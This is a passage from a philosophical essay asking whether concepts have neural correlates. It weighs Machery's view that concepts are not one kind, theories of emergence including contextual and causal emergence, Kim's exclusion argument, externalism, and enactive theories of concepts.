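The difficulties so far have come from differences between brains, but Machery finds one within psychology. He defines a concept of something as the information about it that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most kinds of higher thinking, such as sorting and reasoning. He argues that most people have at least three such bodies of information about dogs. A prototype records what dogs are typically like, a set of exemplars records particular dogs, such as Fido and Rover, and a theory contains causal knowledge, such as why dogs behave as they do. Machery regards these as three concepts of a dog because each holds a different type of information and people often use them in separate processes.

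Machery's evidence is that different experiments call for different explanations. Many findings about how people generalise from one category to another fit theories based on prototypes or exemplars. But landscapers, park workers and taxonomists who were asked to draw conclusions about trees often reasoned from possible causes rather than from how typical a tree was. In another study, between 20 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the example, accepted both sentences in pairs such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery suggests that they consulted a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other.

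On a rival view, prototypes, exemplars and theories are parts of a single concept. Machery replies that when parts of one concept conflict, one should override the other. Someone who associates grandmothers with grey hair will still accept that a young-looking woman with a grandchild is a grandmother. With tomatoes, he argues, neither judgement about whether they are fruit overrides the other. This example isn't conclusive, because the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to think of two meanings, and cooks and botanists do use "fruit" differently.

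If Machery is right, "concept" does not name a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share many scientifically important properties for a common reason. He recommends that psychologists speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead, unless the benefits of the term "concept" clearly outweigh its drawbacks. Researchers looking for the neural correlate of a concept would then be looking for one pattern where there could be several, and better scanners would not solve this problem. For example, a volunteer might use her prototype of an apple to sort pictures and her theory of apples to explain why they rot. A researcher who expected one pattern for "the concept of an apple" would find two, and might wrongly conclude that concepts have no stable correlate, even though each pattern was stable. Researchers can test Machery's proposal by checking whether patterns differ more between types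 of task than between tasks of the same type, as they should if he is right.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf draws a different conclusion from the same variety. As Taylor and Vosgerau (2019) explain in *The Explanatory Role of Concepts*, he accepts that there are several types of concept but argues that they share important functions. People can acquire concepts of every type, combine them with others, use them in inferences, and store and retrieve them through shared memory processes. This argument applies Fodor's defence of money within psychology. Prototypes and theories may both be concepts because of how thinkers use them, just as shells and cheques are both money. The argument preserves concepts as a category but gives neuroscientists no reason to expect all of them to share one neural signature.

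Taylor and Vosgerau doubt that comparing how much each view explains can settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what needs explaining. Machery wants to explain particular ways of sorting and reasoning, and the three narrower terms may be enough for that. Weiskopf also wants to explain how the different representations work together as one system. Both aims are sensible. A researcher looking for neural correlates need not decide whether to keep the word "concept", provided she says which type of information her task requires.

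### Why each level needs the other

Despite their criticism, Bechtel and Mundale still see a role for psychology. Researchers decide where one part of the brain ends and another begins largely by what the parts do. Even Brodmann, who worked from the arrangement of cells, wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function. Without psychological terms, a researcher would have trouble saying what an area of cortex was for, or which of its many differences from the next area mattered.

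Psychologists have learned from anatomy too. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish two routes for visual information, one for what an object is and the other for where it is. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. It later proved too simple because the routes exchange a lot of information, which researchers also learned by studying the brain.

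Fodor's account makes psychology depend on the brain in another way. He held that psychological laws have exceptions, and that explaining these exceptions often requires looking to a lower level. A volunteer who is falling asleep may take longer to confirm "an apple is a fruit" than she earlier took to confirm "a coconut is a fruit". Her concept of a fruit need not have changed, and a physiologist can explain the delay. The generalisation that people confirm typical fruits faster is still useful, and it may be impossible to state without words such as "typical", but it holds only while the person's brain is working in the usual way.

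We may thus need a separate vocabulary for concepts even though every use of a concept depends on neurons. Multiple realisation would make a neural correlate less general, but the correlate would still exist. Experimenters can measure how general a correlate is by checking whether a pattern found in one person also appears in other people, in other tasks and in the same person a month later.

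## What kind of emergence is claimed, and does it rule out neural correlates?

Even with multiple realisation, each concept would still have some neural basis in each person. Gershenson expected no correlates for a different reason, namely that koncepts are emergent properties. Claims of emergence vary greatly in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, in all of them an emergent feature depends on the parts of a system yet has some autonomy from them. They differ on what that autonomy is.

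### Weak and strong emergence

If a feature is weakly emergent, the parts and their arrangement completely determine it, and every physical effect still has a physical cause. On Mark Bedau's account, the feature is autonomous in that it can be derived from facts about the parts only by following the system step by step, as a simulation does. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates this with cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes the Game of Life. There may be no quicker way to learn whether a large pattern will contain gliders after 5,000 ticks than to apply the rule 5,000 times.

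This limits prediction but not observation, since the gliders are easy to find once the 5,000 ticks have passed. To use a neural correlate, a researcher only has to tell from a person's present brain state which concept that person is using, without predicting which one they will use next week. So a concept could be weakly emergent and still have a simple correlate.

Under strong emergence, new powers or laws appear only in complex wholes. The philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 that nobody could deduce certain properties of a whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. The usual objection is that physicists should by now have noticed such extra forces, and Brian McLaughlin found "not a scintilla of evidence" for them. But Broad also held that the parts completely determine the emergent property, so the same elements in the same arrangement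 always have it. A law of that kind is a reliable correlation, which neuroscientists could discover by observation even though they could not deduce it, provided that the relevant whole is the brain and not the brain plus its surroundings.

A feature can also be emergent even if we can explain it through its parts. A ruby is red, although none of its aluminium, oxygen or chromium atoms is. Kistler argues in *The Material Mind* that if emergent properties had to be irreducible, there would be none, and that a property like the ruby's redness can be real and emergent even after physicists have explained it.

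Gershenson didn't say in 2002 which kind of emergence he meant. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2021) defines emergence as information that is present at one scale but not at another. He said he was aiming "just" for an epistemology of emergence, an account of when it is useful to call something emergent. The usefulness of calling a concept emergent can't prevent neurons from correlating with it.

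He also proposed a measure of emergence that runs from 0, when everything about one scale can be inferred from the other, to 1, when nothing can. If we apply this measure to concepts and neurons, a perfect neural correlate would reduce a concept's emergence to 0. Emergence and correlates would then be incompatible only by definition, and nobody could know that concepts were emergent before looking for correlates and failing to find them. The measure also fits badly with one of his own examples, because he describes gliders as emerging from the rules for cells, yet every glider can be identified from a list of the cells.

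### Temperature and the missing context

Gershenson's argument depends on a kind of emergence in which the higher-level description adds something the lower level lacks, and somebody's point of view or situation helps supply it. Contextual emergence comes closest. Bishop and Atmanspacher (2006), in *Contextual Emergence in the Description of Properties*, presented it as a relation between descriptions. The lower-level description is necessary but not sufficient for the higher-level one, and a context supplies the rest.

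Their standard example is temperature, which Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, also uses to show that emergence can be something physical and measurable. No single molecule in a room has a temperature. For a simple gas, the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, *E*, goes with the temperature *T* by the rule

*E* = (3/2)*kT*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is in kelvins. At 20°C, *E* is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Many philosophers have concluded that temperature simply is mean kinetic energy.

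Atmanspacher disagrees in *On Macrostates in Complex Multi-Scale Systems* (2016). The equation shows that temperature and mean kinetic energy go together, not that they are the same. Temperature is defined only in thermal equilibrium, when no heat is flowing between the bodies involved. Under the zeroth law of thermodynamics, two bodies in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other, which is why one thermometer can compare two rooms. The mechanics of molecules contains no such law. Just after someone opens a valve between a hot tank of gas and a cold one, the molecules have a mean kinetic energy, but the gas has no single temperature.

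Equilibrium is therefore the context. A physicist who chooses it can translate it into conditions on the molecules. Their statistical state must stay steady, remain stable under small disturbances and no longer depend on its history. All the arrangements of molecules with the same mean energy then count as one state with one temperature.

Contextual emergence and neural correlates are compatible, even though the first treats the lower level as insufficient and Chalmers defined a neural correlate as sufficient for a mental state. He meant that if a brain is in a certain state, the person is in a certain mental state, such as thinking of an apple. Contextual emergence means that a description of the lower level isn't enough to derive a description of the higher one. Nobody could derive from a list of firing rates alone that they amount to a thought of an apple, because the list doesn't contain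 the notion of such a thought. These claims can both be true, as they are of temperature, which thermometers can still measure.

### From neural states to strings of letters

Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, apply the idea to minds. Their construction goes like this:

1. Describe a brain at one moment by the activity of its *n* neurons. This gives a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and the point moves by some rule as the activity changes.
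2. Divide the space into cells that cover all of it without overlapping. Such a division is a partition, and it treats all the neural states in one cell as equivalent. A mental distinction, such as the one between being awake and being asleep, can supply the partition.
3. Give each cell a letter and write down the letter at every tick. The movement of the brain becomes a string of letters.
4. Check that the partition is stable, so that small changes to the rule do not alter the basic pattern of movement between cells.
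5. Ask whether the partition is generating, which means that each full string belongs to exactly one path through the original space.

Waking and sleeping pass the stability test because, with suitably long ticks, the brain alternates between the two cells. But this partition is not generating, because everyone who keeps regular hours produces the same string, whatever else their neurons are doing. A finer set of mental states can be stable in another way, if the brain can get from any state to any other and the influence of its starting state gradually fades. Such a system can have a generating partition. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) calls constructing one the ultimate ideal of this branch of mathematics, because the strings then fully describe the original dynamics.

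### A good cut and a bad one

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. The state is a number *x* from 0 up to but not including 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part (*x* → 2*x* mod 1). So 0.4 goes to 0.8, which goes to 0.6. One partition cuts the interval at 1/2 into a left half, L, and a right half, R. Another divides it into a middle, M, which runs from 1/4 up to but not including 3/4, and an outside, O.

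| Tick | Start at 0.1 | L or R | M or O | Start at 0.9 | L or R | M or O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | L | O | 0.9 | R | O |
| 1 | 0.2 | L | O | 0.8 | R | O |
| 2 | 0.4 | L | M | 0.6 | R | M |
| 3 | 0.8 | R | O | 0.2 | L | O |
| 4 | 0.6 | R | M | 0.4 | L | M |
| 5 | 0.2 | L | O | 0.8 | R | O |

The cut at 1/2 separates 0.1 from 0.9 at once, and it eventually separates points that are much closer together. The letters are the starting number's binary digits, with L for 0 and R for 1, as *Topological and Ergodic properties of symmetric subshifts* (2013) sets out. Each letter halves the range in which the start could lie, so ten letters locate it to within a thousandth. The whole string picks out a single point, which makes the partition generating.

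The other partition gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same string forever, so no number of further observations will show which path is which. The two starting points are mirror images, since 0.9 is 1 − 0.1, and doubling keeps them so. Whenever one path is at *x*, the other is at 1 − *x*. The cells are symmetrical too, so if *x* is in the middle, 1 − *x* is as well, except at the exact borders, which these two paths never reach.

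(The example simplifies the theory in one respect. Both 0.1 and 0.6 go to 0.2, so nobody can run the rule backwards, and the strings extend only into the future. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes this one-sided case. Atmanspacher and beim Graben assume a reversible rule, with strings that run in both directions.)

Suppose the numbers stand for brain states, and the left half accompanies thoughts of apples and the right half thoughts of pears. A psychologist who sorted the states into "middle" and "outside" could keep records for years without learning which fruit the person was thinking of. She might wrongly conclude that the brain contains no correlate of the difference, because her categories don't separate the left half from the right.

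She might not notice that anything was missing. Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest identifying suitable partitions by how fast their strings produce new information, since a generating partition reaches the maximum. But in this example both partitions reach it. For a starting point chosen at random, each new letter is as unpredictable as a coin toss, whether the letters are L and R or M and O. The second string lacks only the one bit that distinguishes a path from its mirror image, and losing a single bit does not change the rate per tick.

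### Who chooses the partition?

Atmanspacher and beim Graben define the neural correlate of a mental state as the set of neural states in the corresponding cell, so every mental state that emerges in this way has a neural correlate by definition. They also write that, in terms of the brain's dynamics, concepts are "static objects given by the cells of a partition", which is nearly the reverse of Gershenson's slogan that concepts are properties and not objects.

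The neural level alone does not determine which of the countless possible partitions matters. Atmanspacher and beim Graben borrow an example in which only orange things are edible. An animal can survive there by dividing colours into orange and everything else. Its eyes may respond differently to red and yellow, but it can ignore that difference because neither is food. Survival is the context that makes this division matter, and if the edible things were blue, an animal with the same eyes would need a different one.

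This partly supports Gershenson. Someone who knew everything about the animal's colour receptors but nothing about its food could not explain why orange has its own cell. But an animal that reliably bites orange things must treat them alike somewhere between its eyes and its jaws. A researcher who followed the signals along that path would probably find the division in the animal's brain, even if she had to study the animal's diet to understand why the division exists.

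In a study of epilepsy by Carsten Allefeld and colleagues, which Atmanspacher describes, neural recordings suggested candidate states, but context was needed to show which of them mattered. The researchers took recordings from 20 electrodes on the scalp, divided the range of brain states into a fine grid and counted how often the brain moved from each square to each other one. They then looked for groups of squares that the brain seldom left. The best division into two groups matched the difference between seizures and normal periods well. The analysis also suggested further divisions within the normal periods, but the researchers couldn't interpret them because they had no information about what else the patients were doing or feeling.

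The claim that mental categories should form a generating partition is more doubtful. Atmanspacher and beim Graben argue that two psychological theories based on badly chosen partitions may have no well-defined translation between them, which might help explain why psychology is so fragmented. But with a generating partition, someone who had a complete record of a person's mental states could work out the state of every neuron. This is a demanding requirement for concepts, which are useful largely because they discard detail. Mathematicians know generating partitions for very few systems, and no one has found one for a brain. The requirement is better understood as an ideal for a complete psychology than as a test for individual concepts, such as that of an apple.

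### Does the concept do any work?

If neurons determine which concept a person is using, the concept may seem to have nothing left to do. Kim pressed this point in what philosophers call the causal exclusion argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it from five premises that believers in weak emergence accept:

- Emergent features depend on a lower-level base, which guarantees them.
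- They are real.
- They have effects.
- They are distinct from their base.
- Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

Suppose a thought of apples leads a cook to think of pie. The thought of pie has a neural base, and that base has a physical cause, presumably the neural state underlying the thought of apples. By producing the base, this cause also produces the thought of pie. If the thought of apples is a cause too, the thought of pie has two sufficient causes, like the breaking of a window when two rocks, thrown separately, hit it at the same instant. Kim found it implausible that this happens whenever anybody thinks, and concluded that the thought is not distinct from its neural base.

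None of this counts against neural correlates. The first premise already requires a reliable link between thoughts and neural states, and Kim concludes that the two are identical. Even someone who decided that thoughts have no effects could still expect them to have perfect correlates. The argument casts doubt on the idea that the cook thought of pie *because* she thought of apples.

One reply follows Fodor in identifying each particular thought with a particular neural event, while denying that kinds of thought match kinds of neural event. There is then only one event, so the thought and the neural event don't compete as causes. Jessica Wilson has developed another reply, that a thought has some but not all of the causal powers of its neural base. Had a thirsty man's neurons fired slightly differently, he would still have been thirsty and still have reached for the glass. The thought and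 the neural state share the power that moves his arm, so they aren't two separate causes of the movement. *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* compares this reply with a similar one and argues that its advantages come with greater drawbacks than they seem to. Strong emergentists deny that every physical effect has a purely physical cause, so they again face the problem of missing evidence.

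Atmanspacher answers that thoughts cause other thoughts, while neural states determine thoughts without causing them, so the two relations complement each other. But his account requires the mental dynamics to mirror the neural dynamics faithfully, which requires a generating partition.

Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be proportionate to its effect, including what made the difference and leaving out what did not. By this standard, the exact firing of every neuron in the cook's brain is too detailed to be the cause of her thinking of pie, because many other firing patterns would also have led her to think of it. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) builds on this idea but accepts Kim's point that finding a dependence between higher-level features doesn't by itself show that they aren't redundant. It also requires a relation that stays stable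 across a range of background conditions.

Experiments are unlikely to settle whether a higher level affects its own lower level. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to using interventions to test for such an effect unless someone can specify how to change the higher level without directly changing the lower one. Nobody knows how to change what a person is thinking without directly changing their neurons.

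### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to answer Kim mathematically. In 2013 he and two colleagues proposed a theory of causal emergence based on an existing measure called effective information. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the chosen state gives about the next one. If effective information is higher for a coarse description of the system than for a detailed one, the system shows causal emergence.

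In a hypothetical brain with eight states, seven accompany thoughts of apples and one accompanies thoughts of pears. From any apple state, the brain jumps at random to any of the seven, but once in the pear state, it stays there. The effective information of this detailed description is about 0.54 bits. If we group the seven apple states together, "apple" always leads to "apple" and "pear" to "pear", and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

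But the rise comes entirely from a change in the odds. In the detailed description, seven of the eight equally likely starting states were apple states, whereas the coarse one treats apple and pear as equally likely. If we keep the original odds of seven to one, the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic of the theory, raised this problem among others in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges that overall effective information does not increase under the observed odds, but reports gains with other measures of causation.

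In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) therefore replaced effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. In the eight-state brain, a particular apple state leads to any particular next state with probability 1/7, while "apple" leads to "apple" with probability 1. This gain in sufficiency does not depend on giving apples and pears equal odds.

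Part of it, however, comes from asking for a less exact effect. A fairer comparison keeps the effect the same and asks what makes the brain have an apple thought at the next tick. A particular apple state is then fully sufficient, just as "apple" is, but it is less necessary. If the brain had been in one of the other seven states, each equally likely, it would still have had an apple thought next in six cases out of seven, so the necessity of the particular state is only 1/7, compared with 1 for "apple". Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the molecules in the room were enough to produce the reading, but so were countless others, whereas the temperature was necessary.

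This quantifies Yablo's idea of proportion and gives a good reason to cite the thought rather than the neurons when explaining what the cook did. Kim could still answer that the better explanation need not identify any additional causation. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, had already asked whether the original theory measures something that is really causal or really emergent.

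Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if every detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. It therefore requires either noise or different causes with the same effect. He replies that nearly all scientific models contain one or the other, and brains seem to have both. For example, an incoming signal can reliably make a neuron fire without determining exactly which ions cross its membrane.

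Later work on the theory puts less emphasis on finding a single best level. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) classify systems by how their causal workings are spread across scales, from "bottom-heavy" to "top-heavy", with some spread evenly. If the causal workings of brains are spread evenly, there will be no single right level at which to study them. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) treats causal emergence as a form of compression, in which one large-scale variable absorbs effects that several small-scale variables produce only jointly. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) adds that a rise in effective information counts as emergence only if the coarse dynamics is a proper translation of the detailed dynamics. Otherwise, the higher-level description might look orderly but not describe the same system.

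All these versions group detailed states into coarser ones, so they presuppose that the detailed state determines the coarse one. Anyone who knew which of the eight states the imaginary brain was in would know which fruit it was thinking of. In principle, a neuroscientist could use causal emergence to search for correlates by looking for the groups of states that best predict one another, but the search soon becomes impossible without shortcuts as the number of states grows. Just eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

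## How much of a concept depends on the environment?

Measures of causal emergence rest on the assumption that a brain's detailed state determines which concept a person is using. If it does, two people whose brains were in exactly the same state would be using the same concept. Externalists deny this because they think the thinker's surroundings or history also matter. Their arguments are the most careful defence of the part of Gershenson's claim that concerns what is outside the head.

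### Twin Earth and the man with arthritis

Putnam gave the best-known argument that meaning depends on the environment in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, abbreviated XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of either liquid, a man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him neuron for neuron. When they say "water", Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If each were handed a glass of XYZ and called it "water", Oscar would be wrong and his double would be right.

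Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not be identical. This does not matter much, because Putnam told a similar story about two metals. He was writing about the meanings of words, but other philosophers soon applied the argument to thoughts.

*Individualism and the Mental*, a 1979 paper by Tyler Burge, describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including some in the thigh. There he makes no mistake, because his belief is about something else. The two versions of the man have different concepts only because the people around them use the word differently.

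If these verdicts are right, brain activity alone cannot determine which concept a person has, and no neural measure could distinguish Oscar from his double.

Externalism is a much smaller problem for actual experiments. A local telephone number may reach a bakery in one town and a dentist in another, but within one town the number determines who answers. Similarly, volunteers in one laboratory have usually drunk the same kind of water and learned their words from the same community, so differences between their brains could still show whether they are thinking of water or of arthritis. Chalmers requires that the brain be working normally, and an externalist can add that its environment must be normal too.

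### What do the doubles share?

Internalists reply that Oscar and his double have something important in common, since both reach for a glass of the liquid when they are thirsty and expect it to put out a fire. Philosophers call the part of a thought that depends only on the thinker's internal state its narrow content. If a concept is its narrow content, the doubles share a concept, and a brain state could determine which concept they have.

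According to Khalidi, most philosophers are externalists, while many cognitive psychologists are internalists. He thinks psychologists lean towards internalism because most sciences classify things by what they do, not by where they came from. Chemists, for example, do not usually distinguish glucose made in a laboratory from glucose made by a plant. But geologists and biologists often do classify by origin, so psychologists could do the same without being unscientific.

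Narrow content is also hard to put into words. It can't be "water", because on Twin Earth that word applies to a different liquid. "The clear liquid in rivers" is better, but then Oscar's concepts of a liquid and a river need narrow versions of their own. This difficulty gives little reason to doubt that the doubles share something, since they would behave alike in every experiment that didn't involve testing the liquid's chemistry.

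### History and ability together

Khalidi holds that history and ability together determine which concept a thinker has. The relevant history is mainly how the thinker acquired the concept, rather than their current surroundings. If Oscar were moved to Twin Earth overnight, his thoughts about water would still be about H₂O when he woke.

A person's history with a thing is not enough by itself to give them the concept of it. Suppose someone has learned the word "apple" from ordinary speakers and has eaten apples, but thinks they are brown and starchy and grow underground, and cannot tell them from potatoes. A strict externalist would say this person has the concept of an apple but is badly wrong about apples. Khalidi thinks most people would hesitate to say the person has the concept at all, and he treats this as a reason to count what thinkers can distinguish and infer when deciding which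 concepts they have.

Khalidi argues that developmental psychologists already consider the environment as well as the child when they attribute concepts to children. Researchers found that three-month-old infants look longer at someone who reaches a goal inefficiently than at someone who does so efficiently, as if the wasted effort surprised them. The researchers concluded that the infants have the concepts of cause, cost and goal, although they admitted not knowing how richly infants represent them. Khalidi offers two reasons for crediting children with adult concepts on such thin evidence. Children live in the same world as adults and deal with the same things in it, and nearly all of them will become competent speakers of the language around them.

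These reasons may explain why the word "goal" is convenient more than they show what the infants have. A psychologist could use the word for whatever explains the looking times without any view about the role of history. Psychologists also drop the adult label when it fits badly enough. For example, Susan Carey credits preschool children with an undifferentiated concept that covers being animate, active and real, whereas adults have a separate concept for each.

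Still, the account helps with the question of whether Gershenson's frog has a concept of food or of small, dark, moving things. The frog's history favours food, because that is what its ancestors needed to detect, but its abilities favour small, dark, moving things. Khalidi accepts that when history and ability conflict, there may be no fact about whether a thinker has a given concept. This uncertainty comes from the frog and its past, not from the observer.

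### From content to location

None of these arguments shows that concepts are outside the head. A photograph shows one identical twin rather than the other because that twin stood in front of the camera. Examining the print would not reveal which twin it shows, but the print is still in the album. Likewise, Oscar's concept may be about H₂O because of the rivers and taps he has encountered, and still be a representation in his brain. Gershenson's claim that nobody would find concepts by opening the system is about where concepts are, so externalism about content does not support it.

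Enactive theories treat cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, not as a brain process that the surroundings merely set off. Parthemore (2013), in *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory*, applied this view to concepts. He locates them in the interaction between the agent's mind or brain and what the environment offers, rather than in either one alone.

Parthemore starts from Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. In his thesis, *Concepts enacted* (2011), an agent's many spaces map into one "space of spaces", and a similar process joins the spaces of the people in a society. The agent's space of spaces starts with hardly any divisions. The agent keeps dividing it more finely, and distant parts of it become linked. According to Parthemore's *The Genesis and Evolution of Concepts Within the Evolution of Cognition*, this linking happens on a large scale in animals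 that can remember particular episodes. Such an animal can recognise a tree as a tree and also connect it with the animals that were there and what they were doing.

The theory also has to explain where the first divisions come from. Parthemore and Anthony Morse argued in 2010 that concepts and experience arise together, since most concepts need experience to produce them and most experience needs concepts to give it structure. Parthemore's *The Case for Protoconcepts* (2014) proposes that this circle starts with a small innate stock of "protoconcepts", mainly a readiness to find objects, events and properties in the world, along with some sense of space and time. They are too few and too general to count as concepts, and experience cannot revise them. Parthemore says the support for them comes from what they would explain, not from experiments, so for now they are hypothetical.

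Full concepts, by contrast, are always open to revision. No situation exactly repeats an earlier one, so a concept that could not adjust would soon be useless. The change is easy to miss because the word stays the same. People used the word "planet" before and after Copernicus, but before him it covered the Sun and Moon and left out the Earth.

Parthemore says that concepts are constantly revised, but also that people can use a concept in many contexts without substantially changing its meaning. A neural measure may therefore have no constant concept to track, but researchers could look for a neural pattern that is about as stable as the concept. Someone would first have to specify how much change turns one concept into another.

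He agrees with Gershenson that the boundary between an agent and its environment is meaningful only relative to an observer, and he allows that the agent can be that observer. This makes his claim about location weaker than it first appears. If the skull is not a natural boundary, a neuroscientist can still draw one there for her own purposes without being mistaken, and ask how much of the interaction happens inside it.

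Parthemore also keeps a place for representations. He concludes that theorists need to view concepts both as representations and as abilities, and that neither view is the single correct one. A cook peeling apples without thinking about them is exercising an ability. When she stops to reflect on what makes something an apple, she finds a representation. That might only show how concepts seem to people who reflect on them. But if he is right about both, neuroscientists could look for neural correlates of each.

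### When the context changes the concept

Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments on typical fruits helped establish the idea of prototypes, later took a view close to Parthemore's. In *Toward an Ecological Theory of Concepts*, Gabora, Rosch and Aerts (2008) described concepts as bridges between mind and world that help produce meaning, whereas most psychologists had treated them as devices for identifying things.

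The formal version of this account treats a concept as something that can be in different states. A context, such as a sentence, a goal or a physical setting, moves it from one state to another. A model of the concept "pet" lists its states, the relevant contexts and the properties a pet might have. It also gives the probability that each context will turn one state into another, and the weight of every property in every state. The mathematics comes from quantum theory, but the model does not need quantum effects in neurons. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* (2022) recounts that Diederik Aerts was working on a general theory of physical entities when he noticed that the entities did not have to be objects and could equally be concepts.

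One puzzle that led to the model is that people rate a guppy as a good example of a pet fish, but not of a pet or of a fish. If "pet fish" combined the two concepts unchanged, the high rating would be hard to explain. Aerts and Gabora, in *A Theory of Concepts and Their Combinations I*, proposed that "fish" acts as a context for "pet" and puts it into a new state where guppies are typical.

They tested the effect of context by emailing a questionnaire to friends and colleagues, 81 of whom took part. It listed 14 pets and asked how often each would appear in seven situations, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very frequently). These are some of the average ratings:

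| Pet | Just a pet | The pet is a fish | The pet is chewing a bone | The pet shows that its owner is weird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 5.16 | 6.64 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Dog | 6.65 | 0.11 | 6.81 | 0.91 |
| Spider | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 5.96 |

The weights of properties shifted too. On a scale from 0 to 1, "likes to sit on its owner's lap" had a weight of 0.76 for pets in general and 0.01 for pets that are fish. The weight of living in the house, a more typical property, also fell, from 0.94 to 0.58. This drop conflicts with Aerts and Gabora's suggestion that only less characteristic properties, such as sitting on laps, would reveal the effect of "fish" on "pet".

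The ratings show clearly that context matters, but they don't show the guppy puzzle. Participants rated how often they would meet each animal, not how typical it was, and the guppy came fourth of the 14 pets even with no special context. Explaining its rise among fish doesn't require a new kind of mathematics either. Converted into shares, the ratings imply that out of 100 pets, 10 would be goldfish and 9 guppies. If people crossed out every pet on the list that isn't a fish, guppies would make up 47 per cent of the rest, close to the 46 per cent that the participants' ratings gave them.

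Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues (2012), in *The Guppy Effect as Interference*, accept that pet fish are not a particularly good example of the effect, and model a stronger one. The psychologist James Hampton had asked people how typical 16 items were of furniture, of household appliances, and of things that are both. From his ratings, Aerts and colleagues estimated the chance that someone asked for one good example would choose each item. For a television the chances were 0.065 for furniture, 0.092 for appliances and 0.099 for the combination. Their model gives

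chance for "A and B" = ½ (chance for A + chance for B) + interference

The average for the television is about 0.079, so the other 0.02 must come from interference. The name comes from physics, where light passing through two slits forms a pattern that differs from the average of the patterns from each slit alone. Aerts and colleagues take the interference as a sign that a new concept has emerged from the two old ones.

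This would be a good example of emergence if the evidence required that explanation. But they calculated the size of each item's interference from the rating it was meant to explain, so the model was bound to fit. It can describe the ratings, but it did not predict any of them. A higher chance for the combination can also arise without a new concept emerging. Someone asked for an even number or for a prime has many to choose from, but someone asked for an even prime can only say 2. The chance of hearing "2" is highest for the combination because there are no other answers. Hampton's results for "food", "plant" and "food and plant" are harder to explain this way. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) reports that no classical probability model can reproduce them. Even so, this may only mean that people do not use "and" as logicians do.

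Every context in the pet experiment was a sentence. The participants read words and never saw a dog or a bone, so whatever changed was in them, and this is the experiment's most important feature for the question of location. The idea of a state is still useful to neuroscientists because it lets them say that a person has one concept of a pet, which is in different states on different occasions. A brain pattern that varied with the context might then be tracking the concept's state rather than failing to track the concept.

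### Causes or parts?

Something in the environment can affect a concept without being part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have made this objection to many theories that extend the mind beyond the skull. For example, reading a sentence about a bone affects how someone thinks about pets, but that does not make the sentence part of her concept of a pet. Similarly, apples may cause a child to acquire the concept of an apple, and later to use it, while the concept remains entirely inside her.

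Ned Block raised the same objection to an enactive theory of perception. He argued that moving about and exploring things causes people's experiences, but that the same experiences would occur if the right pattern of brain activity arose without any movement or exploration. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, replied by working out what it would take to keep a brain functioning in a vat. It would need fluid to protect it and carry away waste, and a blood supply that adjusts from moment to moment to the activity in each part of the brain. Because the brain produces much of its activity itself, the equipment couldn't run on a fixed schedule set from outside, and the brain and its support system would have to regulate each other. They conclude that the vat would amount to a substitute body, so the thought experiment gives no reason to think that a brain can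 have experiences without a body.

This reply is strong on what keeps a mind running but less helpful on concepts, which Thompson and Cosmelli were not discussing. They report Block's distinction between the total basis of an experience and its core, the part that makes it that experience rather than another. A living body might well belong to the total basis of every thought. But a steady blood supply supports thoughts of apples and thoughts of pears alike, and researchers seeking neural correlates are looking for what differs between them. Thompson and Cosmelli also present the enactive view more as a framework for explaining perception than as a claim about what its physical basis must include. One can accept that any explanation of perception must mention the body and still expect to find the difference between two thoughts in the brain.

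Sometimes the surroundings do seem to be part of a process as well as a cause of it. A conversation, for example, includes the other speaker. Similarly, Beer's simulated agent told circles from diamonds by moving back and forth beneath them as they fell, and it could not do this scanning without a falling object. For enactive theorists to be right, the surroundings must in general be part of the process of using a concept.

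### Thinking with the eyes shut

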